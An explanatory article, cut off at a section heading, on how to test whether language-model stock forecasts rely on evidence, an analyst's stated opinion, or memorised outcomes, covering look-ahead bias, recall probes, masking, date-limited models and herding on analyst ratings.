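# Do language models analyse stocks or repeat the story they read? How to test their forecasts and decide how far to trust them

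## What a stock forecast from a language model can rest on

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large collection of text to continue whatever text it receives. Investors and researchers use these models to rate shares, forecast price movements and, in some systems, place trades. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes models that classify the tone of news and social media posts, extract facts from company reports and earnings calls, or treat a price history as a string of symbols to continue. It also describes systems in which several models divide up the work of a trading desk.

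A language model gives its forecast as a word or a number, and the same forecast can have different origins. The model may have compared the company's sales with its debts, repeated an opinion from the article it was given, or drawn on what it learned in training about the company and how its shares later performed. The difference matters most to someone who wants a second opinion, because a model that repeats the analyst's view adds nothing to it, however fluent the explanation.

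### From prompt to forecast

The user sends the model a prompt, which normally contains an instruction, some documents and a required answer format. In a typical example from *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) told the model that it was an investor, gave it an analyst's report of about 4,000 tokens (word-pieces) on one company, and asked for a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish, with reasons.

The model can find the documents itself. Chen and Pu (2026), in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, gave their model no documents. It searched the live web and scored each stock from −5 (strong sell) to +5 (strong buy). Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, asked for probabilities on yes-or-no questions about world events. Their model writes search queries, retrieves articles from before the forecast date, grades them for relevance and summarises those that pass. It then produces five forecasts,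 and the system reports the median. In both designs, the model's searches and filters partly determine its narrative context, meaning the news, commentary, ratings and prevailing opinion that accompany the question.

The form of a forecast limits what we can learn from it. A rating of "bullish" doesn't show how strongly the model favoured that answer. If the model instead gives a probability that the stock will rise, we can see it fall from 0.95 to 0.55, a change we would miss if we only counted how often the forecast switched direction.

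Four measures recur in this field:

- The return on a share is its change in price over a period divided by its starting price; Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, apply the same formula to the value of a whole portfolio.
- The base rate is how often an outcome occurs anyway, such as the share of stocks that rise in a given month.
- Alpha is the return beyond what exposure to the market would have earned, and many researchers also subtract the return from other common exposures, such as a tilt towards small companies.
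- The Brier score is the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so that lower is better.

The base rate is harder to beat than it sounds. In Lu and Zhang's set of 500 questions, the answer was yes 15% of the time. Someone who ignored the news and answered 0.15 to every question would have had a Brier score of 0.127, better than any small model in the experiment achieved.

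### Three sources of the same answer

Here is an invented analyst's note on an invented company.

> We rate Calder Pumps (CLDR) a buy. In the quarter to 30 June 2023 revenue rose 4% to $212 million, while net debt climbed from $90 million to $140 million. Management has again shown impressive discipline. Orders for the coming quarter are down 11% on a year earlier. We see this dip as a pause before an exciting recovery.

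| Words in the note | Source they feed | What they offer the model |
|---|---|---|
| "revenue rose 4% to $212 million"; "net debt climbed from $90 million to $140 million"; "orders … are down 11%" | Evidence | Facts that bear on the company's future value |
| "a buy"; "impressive discipline"; "dip"; "a pause before an exciting recovery" | Framing and opinion | The writer's tone, emphasis and conclusion |
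| "Calder Pumps (CLDR)"; "30 June 2023" | Parametric memory | A name and a date that can call up what the model retained from training |

The facts in this note lean negative and the opinion is positive. An answer of "bullish" could come from the opinion, or from a reading of the facts that gives great weight to revenue. If Calder were a real company whose shares had soared in July 2023, the answer could also come from the model's memory of that rise. "Bearish" is no easier to trace, because it could come from the negative facts or from memory of a fall. Some words mix fact and opinion. "Dip", for example, reports the drop in orders but also makes it sound small.

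Users usually hope a forecast rests on **evidence**. Such a forecast can still be wrong, because the same fact can affect a stock's price differently depending on the conditions. In Zhang and Zhang's example, investors may welcome a report of unexpectedly strong hiring when inflation is falling, but sell when the economy is overheating because they expect higher interest rates.

**Framing** is the tone, emphasis or stated opinion of a text, as distinct from the facts it reports. Psychologists and economists studied its effect on people long before language models existed. *Framing Matters* (2026) describes the effect as a difference in presentation that changes judgment while the facts stay the same. In its purest form, framing involves no opinion, as in a prompt from *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) about someone considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's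 startup. One version gives a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive outcome, and another gives a 40% chance that it will not. The odds are the same, so any systematic difference in the advice must come from the wording.

How strongly models respond to gain and loss wording seems to depend on the model, so a result for one is a poor guide to another. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) let models open cards with further information before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. In most of the models tested, the extra information did not remove the effect of the wording. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Ge and colleagues in which reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were largely unaffected by the wording. Neither experiment used company reports.

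**Parametric memory** is what a model retains from training, as opposed to what it reads in the prompt. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2026) reports an example from a trading simulation that gave a model prices and figures computed from them, but no news or company accounts. When the model could see a stock's real ticker, it called the company a "defensive blue-chip", a description that was not in the price data, and bought more. When the researchers replaced the ticker with an unfamiliar code and kept the numbers the same, the model declined to trade in all 25 trials. The numbers alone were not enough to produce the purchase, though this was a quick check on one model, and the unfamiliar code may itself have encouraged caution.

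In that case the model recalled a reputation, but it can also recall the outcome itself. This produces look-ahead bias, which is inflated accuracy on past dates because the training data included what happened next. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) point out in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* that the usual check, comparing forecasts with outcomes, cannot separate reasoning from recall, because both make the forecast look good.

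### Independent analysis as a pattern of behaviour

We can't tell from a model's answer what its forecast is based on, so we have to define independent analysis by how the forecast responds to changes in the input. A forecast counts as independent analysis if it changes when the evidence changes and stays the same when only the framing does.

Each half of the definition catches failures that the other misses. A model that outputs "neutral" for every report is unaffected by an analyst's enthusiasm, but it is useless. A model that bases its forecast on a memorised price rise is just as steady. It will still output "bullish" if the Calder note is rewritten in the gloomiest prose, which makes it look independent, but its forecast also stays the same when the order figures change. A model that reacts to everything will respond properly to a rise in debt, but also to the word "exciting".

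The definition doesn't cover accuracy. An independent forecaster can still weigh the facts badly, and one that herds, adopting an opinion because the context states it, will be right whenever that opinion is right. Also, not every change in the evidence should change the answer. If Calder's debt had been $141 million instead of $140 million, a sensible forecaster would keep the same rating. A fair test of the first half of the definition therefore needs a change large enough to matter and a defensible view of which way it should move the rating.

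### Why using the news is not a fault

A good forecaster uses the news, because it carries information about companies. In *The Inefficient Pricing of News*, Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues (2026) removed from news text the part that a stock's existing characteristics already predict. The remainder, which they call "pure news", had more than twice the raw text's power to predict monthly returns, and it predicted them up to 18 months ahead. They attribute this partly to investors underreacting to negative and quantitative topics, and partly to investors overreacting to ambiguous topics that attract a lot of attention.

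Opinion can also carry information, so the division in the table above is too neat. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026) reviews research on analysts' prose, including a 2014 study by Huang, Zang and Zheng. They found that the text of analysts' reports gave investors information beyond the earnings forecasts, recommendations and target prices published with it. One explanation in that literature is that an analyst may sense a change before being able to quantify it, so it appears first in the wording. It may therefore be reasonable for a model to give some weight to an analyst's tone.

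There are two reasons to give analysts' opinions little weight. The first is that most ratings are bullish, so a bullish rating does little to distinguish one company from another. In Hu and Zhao's collection of 8,868 reports, analysts rated 72% of the companies bullish and 0.3% bearish. When Hu and Zhao graded the same companies by their later returns, about 30% were bullish and 30% bearish. The gap does not mean that 42% of the ratings were wrong, because their method sorts stocks by rank, which largely fixes those shares in advance. The second reason is double counting. A user who has read an analyst's report and then asks a model about it may take agreement as confirmation, when the model has only repeated the analyst's opinion.

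Having information also doesn't guarantee a profit, partly because prices may already reflect the news. Zhang and Zhang recount an experiment in which a wealth management firm showed people the next day's *Wall Street Journal* front page and let them bet on the market. The participants predicted the market's direction correctly 51.5% of the time. About 45% of them lost money, and 16% lost everything.

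### The headline study of 2023 and what followed

Much of the current interest goes back to Lopez-Lira and Tang's *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023). They told the model to pretend to be a financial expert and asked whether a headline was good or bad for a named company's stock price in the short term. The model answered YES, NO or UNKNOWN, which they scored as 1, −1 and 0, and added one sentence of explanation. The October 2025 version of the paper covers 4,123 American companies between October 2021 and May 2024. Their GPT-4 model's training data ended in September 2021, so it could not have read about the outcomes.

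One headline reported that the insurer Cigna had called off its pursuit of a rival, Humana, and planned a big share buyback. A commercial data vendor's software scored the headline as positive for Humana. GPT-4 answered NO, with the explanation that Humana's shareholders could lose the premium a buyer would have paid.

Lopez-Lira and Tang then built a portfolio that bought the stocks with good scores and bet against those with bad ones. For news released overnight, the portfolio's direction was right on 93.3% of days, measured from the previous close to the next opening. Nobody could have earned the return over that period, because the previous close came before the news. A trader who traded at the opening would have been right on 58% of days, for an average gain of 0.34% a day before costs. This gain was much larger among small companies. Overall, the gain disappeared once a round trip of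 buying and selling cost 0.2%. It also shrank over time, and the strategy's Sharpe ratio (its return above the risk-free rate divided by its volatility) fell from 6.54 in late 2021 to 1.22 in early 2024.

The study is good evidence that GPT-4 could extract something useful from a headline. It is less informative about whether that came from the facts or the tone, since a headline mixes both in a dozen words. Predicting investors' first reaction is an especially weak test of independence, because they read the same headline and a model that only registered its tone would often predict what they did. There is some sign that GPT-4 did more than this. When Lopez-Lira and Tang put GPT-4's scores and the vendor's into one regression, only GPT-4's still predicted the later movement. That rules out one vendor's measure of tone as the explanation, but GPT-4 could have been either reading tone more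 skilfully or reasoning about the facts.

Later results are mixed. Gao and colleagues repeated the design on dates inside a model's training period and found that memory accounted for part of the apparent skill. Chen and Pu avoided this problem by collecting forecasts live, each night from April 2025 to January 2026, for about 1,000 large American companies. The 20 stocks their model ranked highest earned an alpha of 0.18% a day, while the stocks it ranked lowest did no worse than the market. Nine months is a short record for a strategy that holds only 20 stocks. Zhu and colleagues ran ten models on Chinese shares with names and dates hidden. They attribute the returns largely to the market and to broad styles of stock. Stock-picking alpha was close to zero for one model and negative for the other nine. Those models saw only price data, so their poor results are weak evidence of what a model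 can do with news. None of these profit figures identifies which words in the input produced a forecast.

### Changing one thing at a time

To find out what a forecast rests on, a tester has to change the input. In a perturbation test, the tester changes one part, keeps the rest the same and checks whether the forecast changes. To test the response to the recommendation in the Calder note, the tester might replace "a buy" with "a sell" and keep every figure the same. To test the response to evidence, the tester would keep "a buy", turn the 11% fall in orders into an 11% rise and rewrite the last sentence, which mentions the dip. To test for memory, the tester would hide the name and date. The usual measure is the flip rate, the share of forecasts that change direction.

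A raw flip rate means little by itself, because models often give different answers to the same question. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) sent identical requests to 14 commercial deployments, five times on each of two days. None returned the same output every time, and 12 of the 14 changed at least one label. On financial tasks, *LLM Output Drift* (2025) found that two small models were perfectly consistent at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from word choice, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B was consistent only 12.5% of the time.

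A tester needs to know the noise floor, which is how much a forecast varies when the same input is run again. Lu and Zhang measured it for one forecaster by running it twice on the same questions. The probabilities differed by 0.06 on average, and 12% of the forecasts crossed 0.5, even though each forecast was already the median of five attempts.

Averaging over more runs reduces the noise in a model's forecasts. Chen and Pu asked their model about each of 30 stocks roughly 350 times. When they split the repeated scores for each stock and date into two halves, the averages of the halves correlated at 0.94. The single scores they used for trading correlated with the repeated-query averages at only 0.63. The 0.94 applies to averaged forecasts, which almost nobody uses, since most people ask only once.

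A model may also react to the mere fact of an edit, and repetition does not address this. The tester therefore needs a placebo, a change that should not matter. For example, the Calder note might open with "We publish this note every quarter" instead of the rating. Lu and Zhang's placebo was a set of five balanced articles added to each question. With the same forecaster, it made 30% of the forecasts that had been below 0.5 rise above it, and 17% of those that had been above 0.5 fall below it. If they had added five slanted articles and compared the result only with the noise floor, they would have blamed the slant for movement that balanced articles also cause.

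Suppose reversing the analyst's rating flips 31 forecasts in 100, a plain rerun flips 12, and the placebo flips 17. The placebo figure already includes the noise from rerunning, so the tester subtracts only the 17 and attributes about 14 flips in 100 to the rating. Reporting all 31 would more than double the herding estimate.

A forecast that stays the same when a tester changes the evidence is worrying. Li and colleagues altered the events, prices and financial indicators given to five trading systems and found that between 69% and 82% of the predictions did not change. They attribute this to memorised history, which is plausible because the test used famous companies and dates inside the model's training period. But a system choosing among buy, sell and hold can also make the same choice when the new evidence has lowered its confidence, and some of the alterations may have been too small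 to justify a different trade.

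## Ruling out memory of the outcome

A tester should check for memory first, because it can spoil every later test. A forecast based on a remembered price rise, as in the Calder example, stays the same when the tester changes the framing or the evidence. The tester can't learn from it how the model treats a company whose future it has not read about.

The check starts by comparing the date of the outcome with the model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. A model can't have memorised an outcome that came after its cutoff. The date of the document matters less, so a model with a December 2023 cutoff can fairly forecast from an earnings call held that autumn, as long as the result it predicts came in 2024.

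An accurate forecast proves little if the outcome came before the model's training cutoff, because the model may remember it. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found that GPT-4o could give the exact level of the S&P 500 index on some dates before its October 2023 cutoff, but made large errors on others, with no visible pattern. Telling the model to ignore what it remembered did not help. The researchers told it to use nothing from after 2010 and asked whether quarterly economic growth would be above or below its long-run average. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters through 2010 and 98.0% of the time for quarters between then and its real cutoff. For quarters after its real cutoff, it was right 40% of the time, though there were only five.

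### Asking for the outcome without the news

Gao and colleagues designed a test that measures recall separately from the forecast. In the June 2026 version they applied it to Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with a December 2023 cutoff. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model for an ordinary forecast: is this headline good, bad or neutral for the company's stock price?
2. In a separate prompt, give only the company's name, its ticker and the date of the next trading day. Ask whether the closing price went up or down that day, and tell the model to answer "unknown" if it does not recall.
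3. Read the probability that the model assigns to each of the three permitted words. The model computes these before it produces any answer. Add the two directional ones to get the Lookahead Propensity, $\text{LAP} = P_{\text{up}} + P_{\text{down}}$.
4. Repeat this for thousands of headlines, and check whether the ordinary forecasts are more accurate where LAP is high.

Given no news, a model with a LAP near 1 still predicts a direction, while a model with a LAP near 0 abstains.

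Their clearest example is Kodak. On 28 July 2020 the company announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by about 318%. When Gao and colleagues gave the model only Kodak's name, its ticker and the date 29 July 2020, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999 and each of the other answers less than 0.00001. In the ordinary prompt, which included a headline about the loan, it answered "good" with full confidence. Since the model was nearly certain of a rise without the headline, that answer may not have come from reading it.

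Kodak is an extreme case. Across 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, the average LAP was 0.41. The model put nearly all the probability on "unknown" on about 42% of the company-days, and LAP was at least 0.95 on about 23%. In 2024, after the cutoff, LAP was at most 0.0001 on all 7,806 recall questions. This drop is good evidence that LAP reflects what was in the training data.

LAP measures how firmly the model commits to a direction, but a firm answer can be wrong. To test whether the answers contained real information, Gao and colleagues used $P_{\text{up}} - P_{\text{down}}$ to forecast next-day returns. On company-days with above-median LAP, a certain "up" was associated with a return 0.31 percentage points higher than no lean. They found no effect on the other company-days. A difference of 0.31 points is small for a model that supposedly remembers the answer, since half the returns in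 the sample lay outside the range from −1.0% to +1.1%. Many of the model's confident answers were therefore probably wrong, although part of the explanation may be that the regression removes each day's market-wide movement, which the model may also have remembered.

The last step is a regression. Leaving out the adjustments for company and date, it is

$$r = a + b\,F + c\,\text{LAP} + d\,(F \times \text{LAP}),$$

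where $r$ is the next day's return in percent and $F$ is the headline forecast, scored +1 for good, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad. The effect of the forecast is $b + d \times \text{LAP}$. If memory plays no part, the forecast should work equally well at every level of LAP, and $d$ should be close to zero.

When Gao and colleagues left LAP out, a forecast one step higher, such as good instead of neutral, went with a 0.21% higher return. With LAP included, $b$ was 0.141 and $d$ was 0.162, so one step went with a 0.14% higher return when LAP was 0 (no recall) and a 0.30% higher return when LAP was 1 (full certainty about a direction). A rise of one standard deviation in LAP added 0.067 percentage points to the effect of one step, about 32% of the original 0.21%. The average LAP is almost the same as its standard deviation, so roughly a third of the average effect of the headline forecasts went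 with recall. For forecasts of companies' capital spending from earnings calls, a rise of one standard deviation in LAP added about 12% to the effect.

After the cutoff, $d$ was no longer statistically significant. Gao and colleagues treat this as confirmation, but LAP hardly varied in 2024, so the regression couldn't have detected its effect. The link between forecasts and returns after the cutoff is more informative. A one-step increase in the headline forecast still went with a 0.44% higher return, so the model could extract something useful from news without any memory of the outcome.

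### Where the recall test can go wrong

*Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (He, 2026), a conference discussion of an earlier draft, points out that the recall prompt and the forecasting prompt are different questions. A model may remember an outcome without using it when it reads the headline. It may also fail to recall an outcome from a date alone but remember it when it reads the headline.

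He also raised the concern that recall tends to be strongest for large companies and dramatic periods, when headlines may predict returns better for unrelated reasons. That would make $d$ positive even if memory contributed nothing. One control is to repeat the recall question with the wrong date or the wrong company. If memory is responsible, only the correct date and company should reproduce the result.

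The regression can also miss perfect recall. The model might remember nothing about one group of stocks but forecast their returns as well as the news allows, while for another group it recalls the actual return and gives that as its forecast. In both groups, a forecast one point higher goes with a return one point higher on average. The slopes are the same, so $d$ is zero, even though the second group's forecasts are pure recall. The June version of the paper excludes this case by assumption. A clearly positive $d$ therefore suggests recall, but a $d$ of zero does not rule it out.

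Someone with a single forecast can't run a regression but can still ask the date-only question. If the service doesn't return probabilities, asking ten times and counting the answers is a rough substitute. If the model returns a direction for the true date but "unknown" for neighbouring dates, being right should not count in the forecast's favour. An answer of "unknown" for the true date is weaker evidence that the model hasn't memorised the outcome. Lopez-Lira and colleagues note that any such question gives only a lower bound on what the model has memorised, because different wording might retrieve more.

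Comparing two models with different cutoffs avoids some of these problems. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (Izadyar, 2026) used GPT-4o to forecast currencies from economic data releases with the dates removed. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, two years before GPT-4o's. If the profits had come from memory, GPT-3.5 should have fallen behind in those two years, but it did not. Both models faced the same market, so a change in market conditions could not have produced a false result. Izadyar also asked GPT-4o to guess the year of each release, and it was right only 5.6% of the time.

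Attempts to detect memorised forecasts one at a time have gone less well. Membership inference methods use a model's word probabilities to estimate whether its training data contained a given text. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) applied five of these methods to seven models with up to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The paper's first version reported that filtering out suspect forecasts improved a portfolio's Sharpe ratio by 49%. The second version withdraws that result. The first had charged trading costs to the rival strategies but not to its own. It had also treated dates three weeks apart as consecutive trading days, which inflated every Sharpe ratio about 4.5 times. After the corrections, no filter beat using all the forecasts.

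The detection scores also failed. Roy and colleagues tested whether the scores could identify which models had a given date in their training data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the raw scores reached 0.99, but this mostly reflected other differences between the models. After adjusting for those differences, the researchers got results between 0.49 and 0.54. Larger models may memorise more and be easier to detect, but these scores aren't reliable enough to filter remembered outcomes out of a set of forecasts.

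### Five trading systems before and after the cutoff

*Profit Mirage* uses trading profits to test for memory. Li and colleagues ran five published trading systems (FinMem, FinAgent, QuantAgent, FinCON and TradingAgents) on GPT-4o. The systems traded Nasdaq-100 stocks in the second and third quarters of 2021, which GPT-4o's training data covered, and in the second half of 2024, after the model's October 2023 cutoff. The researchers chose these periods because the market rose by similar amounts in each (13.79% and 13.35%).

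All five systems did much worse after the cutoff. Their Sharpe ratios fell by between 51% (QuantAgent) and 62% (FinCON), and their total returns fell by 50% to 72%. Li and colleagues conclude that the earlier profits came from memorised history.

Memory probably contributed, but this comparison can't show how much. Two periods with the same market return can differ in which stocks led the market and how sharply prices moved. American short-term interest rates were also near zero in 2021 but above 4% in the second half of 2024, and the Sharpe ratio measures only the return above that rate. The higher rate would lower the ratio even if a system traded equally well, but it can't explain the fall in total returns.

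Trading strategies also decay for reasons unrelated to memory. Lopez-Lira and Tang's strategy of trading on news headlines lost most of its Sharpe ratio even though the whole test period came after their model's training cutoff. *Profit Mirage* needed a control, such as running the same five systems on a model whose training data covered both periods. If returns had still halved, a difference between the periods would have been a more likely explanation than memory.

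Li and colleagues' memory audit is a more direct test. They wrote 2,000 questions about market events between January 2022 and June 2023 and put them to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3.

| Type of question | Rule for scoring | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Price on a given day | Full point within 1%, half a point within 3% | 85.37% |
| Price trend over weeks or months | Half a point for direction, half for size | 90.23% |
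| Which stocks or sectors did best or worst | Full point for a close answer, half for a near miss | 89.83% |
| Effect of a major event | Points for matching the market's actual reaction | 92.94% |

The price questions give the most convincing evidence of memory, even though the models scored lowest on them. Nobody can work out Nvidia's closing price on 15 March 2022 to within 1% by reasoning. The event questions are easier to answer without memory. For example, a sensible guess could earn some credit on the question about how the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank affected technology stocks. The audit shows that the models had stored a great deal about this period, but not that a trading system used that information.

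The altered-input test was meant to fill that gap. It covered ten famous stocks, with 30 important dates for each, and some of the alterations were drastic, such as replacing a price history with a random sequence. The share of predictions that did not change ranged from 69% for TradingAgents to 82% for FinMem.

Those figures make the systems look less responsive than they were, because a system's confidence can change when its choice does not. Among the predictions that kept their direction, confidence changed by about 0.13 on average for FinMem and 0.30 for TradingAgents. Some agreement would also arise by chance. If a system answered "buy" 80% of the time and split the rest evenly between "sell" and "hold", two unrelated sets of its answers would match 66% of the time.

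Some of the unchanged forecasts may also have been correct, since not every alteration justifies a different trade. The test again lacks a comparison with dates after the cutoff. If the same alterations left forecasts unchanged there too, the cause would be a general failure to update or a bias towards buying, since the systems could not have memorised the outcome.

A fourth experiment gives the best evidence that stored outcomes can affect forecasts, because the researchers controlled what went into training. They trained two small models further on data about the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones index from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. On data outside the training set, accuracy fell by 22% and 18% relative to its starting level. Such concentrated training may affect a model more than a few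 articles among trillions of words would, so the effect may not be as large in ordinary models.

### What each remedy costs and misses

| Remedy | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test only on outcomes after the cutoff | A short record that starts again with each new model | Remembered reputations and false memories |
| Hide names and dates | Loss of useful context | Companies that the model can still identify |
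| Train models on dated text | Computing time, and much weaker models | How a large model would read the same text |
| Suppress later knowledge while the model answers | Extra models and access to word probabilities | Memories that the suppression does not target |

**Testing after the cutoff** is the only one of these remedies that rules out memory of the outcome in the model people actually use, but it leaves a small sample. Gao and colleagues had twelve years of headlines before Llama's cutoff and one year after it, and one year may contain only one kind of market. If the model can search the web, the tester must also make sure it can't find pages written after the forecast date.

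**Hiding names and dates** lets a tester use the longer history. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, replaced company and product names in headlines with "Blahblahblah" and asked GPT-3.5 whether the news was good or bad. On dates inside the training period, trading on its answers earned more with the masked headlines than with the originals. The returns were 0.31% a day against 0.25% in one collection of headlines, and 0.14% against 0.11% in another, limited to large companies. Only the second difference was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Glasserman and Lin had expected the original headlines to do better, because the model could use the names to recall what happened next.

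Glasserman and Lin call the cause a **distraction effect**: general knowledge about a company interferes with the reading of the news. When a headline reported that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion, GPT-3.5 rated it bad for Allergan's stock, citing debt and integration problems. With Allergan's name hidden, it rated the same headline good. The shares rose 6% at first, but the deal collapsed six months later. The model may have used its knowledge of that collapse to answer a question about the next day. Memory of later events can therefore make a short-term forecast worse, so a poor backtest does not prove that a model had no such memory.

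Masking works only if the model can't identify the company. Engelberg, Manela, Mullins and Vulicevic developed a stricter version, entity neutering. One model masks and paraphrases the text, a second tries to name the company, and the process repeats until the second model fails. According to a seminar abstract from the Universidad de Chile, models that read more than 500,000 neutered news articles identified the company no more often than chance. Among the articles that stayed anonymous, the tone the model extracted matched that of the original more than 90% of the time.

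Long documents about famous companies are harder to disguise. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues neutered earnings calls, GPT-4o still identified the company in every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. For Apple, it also named the correct quarter and year 92% of the time. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a much broader set of American companies, and GPT-4o-mini identified 67% of them after simple masking and 9% after neutering.

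Masking also removes information that a forecaster should use. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company that lays off 10,000 people. This suggests deepening trouble at a struggling retailer, but may suggest good cost control at a profitable technology company. The two announcements look the same when the name and number are hidden.

They measured this loss on earnings calls held after the model's cutoff, when it could not have memorised the outcome. The model scored each company's risk of a credit-rating downgrade within twelve months. When it read the original text, a score one standard deviation higher went with a 6.1-percentage-point higher chance of an actual downgrade. The two kinds of masking reduced this to 4.7 and 4.9 points. They also found no sign that scores from the original text predicted downgrades better before the cutoff than after it, which suggests that there was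 little bias for masking to remove in this task and that it mainly removed useful information.

Masking can lower accuracy by removing useful information as well as by stopping the model from remembering the outcome. Applying the same masking to forecasts after the model's training cutoff, where it has no outcome to remember, shows how much of the drop comes from lost information. For the Calder note, a tester could hide the name, ticker and date, keep the revenue, debt and order figures, and ask the model to name the company. If it can, the masking has failed.

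**Models trained only on text from before a cutoff date** avoid the problem by design. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, one for each yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024. Each took about 2,000 hours to train on a single high-end chip. To forecast from a headline, they used the model whose data ended the year before the headline appeared. The portfolio based on these forecasts had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20. The ratio rose to 3.65 when they used the 2024 model, whose training data often covered the outcomes, for every year.

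Yan and colleagues then split the 2024 model's scores into the part that matched the earlier model and the part that differed. A one-standard-deviation rise in the differing part was associated with a 0.264% higher next-day return, which they attribute to look-ahead bias. Better training text could also explain the result, but they argue that this is unlikely, partly because a similar family of models performed steadily across cutoff years.

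Other papers on dated models describe the bias as small. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) reports only modest look-ahead bias in forecasts of returns from news. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), a dated model earned a Sharpe ratio of 0.95 and an ordinary model earned 1.76, but the ordinary model was larger, so the gap reflects both memory and ability. These papers differ from *DatedGPT* partly in emphasis, because a rise from 3.20 to 3.65 is only 14%. Both effects are far smaller than the halving in *Profit Mirage*, which involved months of trading in well-known stocks, so a tester can't apply a correction from one task to another.

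The dated models are also weak. On a standard four-option multiple-choice exam, the 2024 *DatedGPT* model scored 23.7%, no better than guessing. It can sort headlines, but it is a poor substitute for a model that can evaluate a long analyst report.

**Suppressing later knowledge** is a cheaper alternative that keeps the large model. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, trained one small model on the material to forget and another on the material to keep. As the large model writes, their method adjusts its score for each possible next word:

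$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{large} + \alpha\,(\text{keep} - \text{forget}).$$

The method makes a word less likely if the "forget" model gives it a higher probability than the "keep" model does, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. It sharply reduced a model's recall of company mergers, with almost no loss on a general knowledge test. It can go wrong when the small models use a different answer format from the large one. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) proposes a related method that adapts the suppression to the company and date. With either method, the tester should run the recall question again afterwards, because a model that no longer states an outcome may still be biased towards it.

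### When the memory is wrong

What a model remembers about earlier events can affect its forecasts of events after its training cutoff. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon studied this in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) with four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They used questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. For each new question, they found the ten most similar past questions and checked whether the model recalled their outcomes.

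Forecasts were worst when the model remembered past questions wrongly. For each of the ten past questions that it remembered wrongly rather than partly correctly, the squared error of its forecast was about 0.020 higher. For each that it did not remember at all, the error was about 0.007 higher. These results do not show that false memories caused the errors, because a model may both remember and forecast poorly on topics that its training data covered thinly. Also, few of the questions resembled a daily stock forecast.

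The finding still matters for stocks because many of Llama's confident answers about past prices seem to have been wrong. If a model's answer includes the claim that a company's shares always recover after a weak quarter, the user should check the price record, even when the forecast is for next month.

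## Testing whether the forecast copies an opinion in the text

Even if a model can't remember the outcome, its forecast may just repeat the analyst's opinion. A tester can check for this by giving the model three versions of the same document: one with the opinion intact, one with it removed and one with a false opinion in its place.

The tester makes three versions of the Calder note, one with the original "a buy", one with no rating and one with "a sell". The tester gives each version to the model several times, in a new conversation each time, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

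If the model agrees with the analyst more often when it can see the rating, the rating probably influenced it. The evidence is stronger if the model also adopts the false rating. The true rating usually fits the rest of the report, so a model could often reach it by reading carefully, without copying it.

### True, missing and false ratings on 8,868 reports

Hu and Zhao ran this test on their collection of analyst reports, which covers nine sectors. The reports state the rating in the first sentence, as in "We are maintaining our HOLD rating on Oracle Corp." They deleted that sentence in the second version. In the third, they changed the rating to another, such as SELL, and left the rest of the report unchanged.

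Their results cover 19 models. Four are commercial: GPT-5.1 (called GPT-5 in the results), GPT-4.1 (called GPT-4), Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4 Sonnet. The other 15 are open models, most with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

They measured copying with a herding score:

$$\text{Herding score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(m_i, a_i),$$

where $N$ is the number of reports, $m_i$ is the model's rating for report $i$, and $a_i$ is the rating it is compared with. $I$ is 1 if the two match and 0 if they do not. For the first two versions, $a_i$ is the analyst's true rating, even when the model can't see it. For the third, it is the false rating.

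The table gives the scores for nine of the models, in percent. The last column is calculated from the two before it, as explained below.

| Model | True rating shown | True rating removed | False rating shown | Minimum influence of the false rating (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.6 | 87.4 | 33.5 | 21 |
| GPT-4 | 95.9 | 89.5 | 48.8 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 97.1 | 91.0 | 46.0 | 37 |
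| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.6 | 79.5 | 35.9 | 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4 | 78.8 | 60.4 | 39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.3 | 84.4 | 36.9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 78.0 | 57.3 | 55.9 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.4 | 84.5 | 18.8 | 3 |
| gemma-7b | 97.6 | 87.6 | 11.5 | 0 |

All 19 models agreed with the analyst more often when they could see the rating, by 6 to 21 percentage points. GPT-5's agreement rose by 7 points, but it could have risen by at most 12.6, because GPT-5 already agreed with the analyst on 87.4% of reports without seeing the rating.

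### What the false ratings prove

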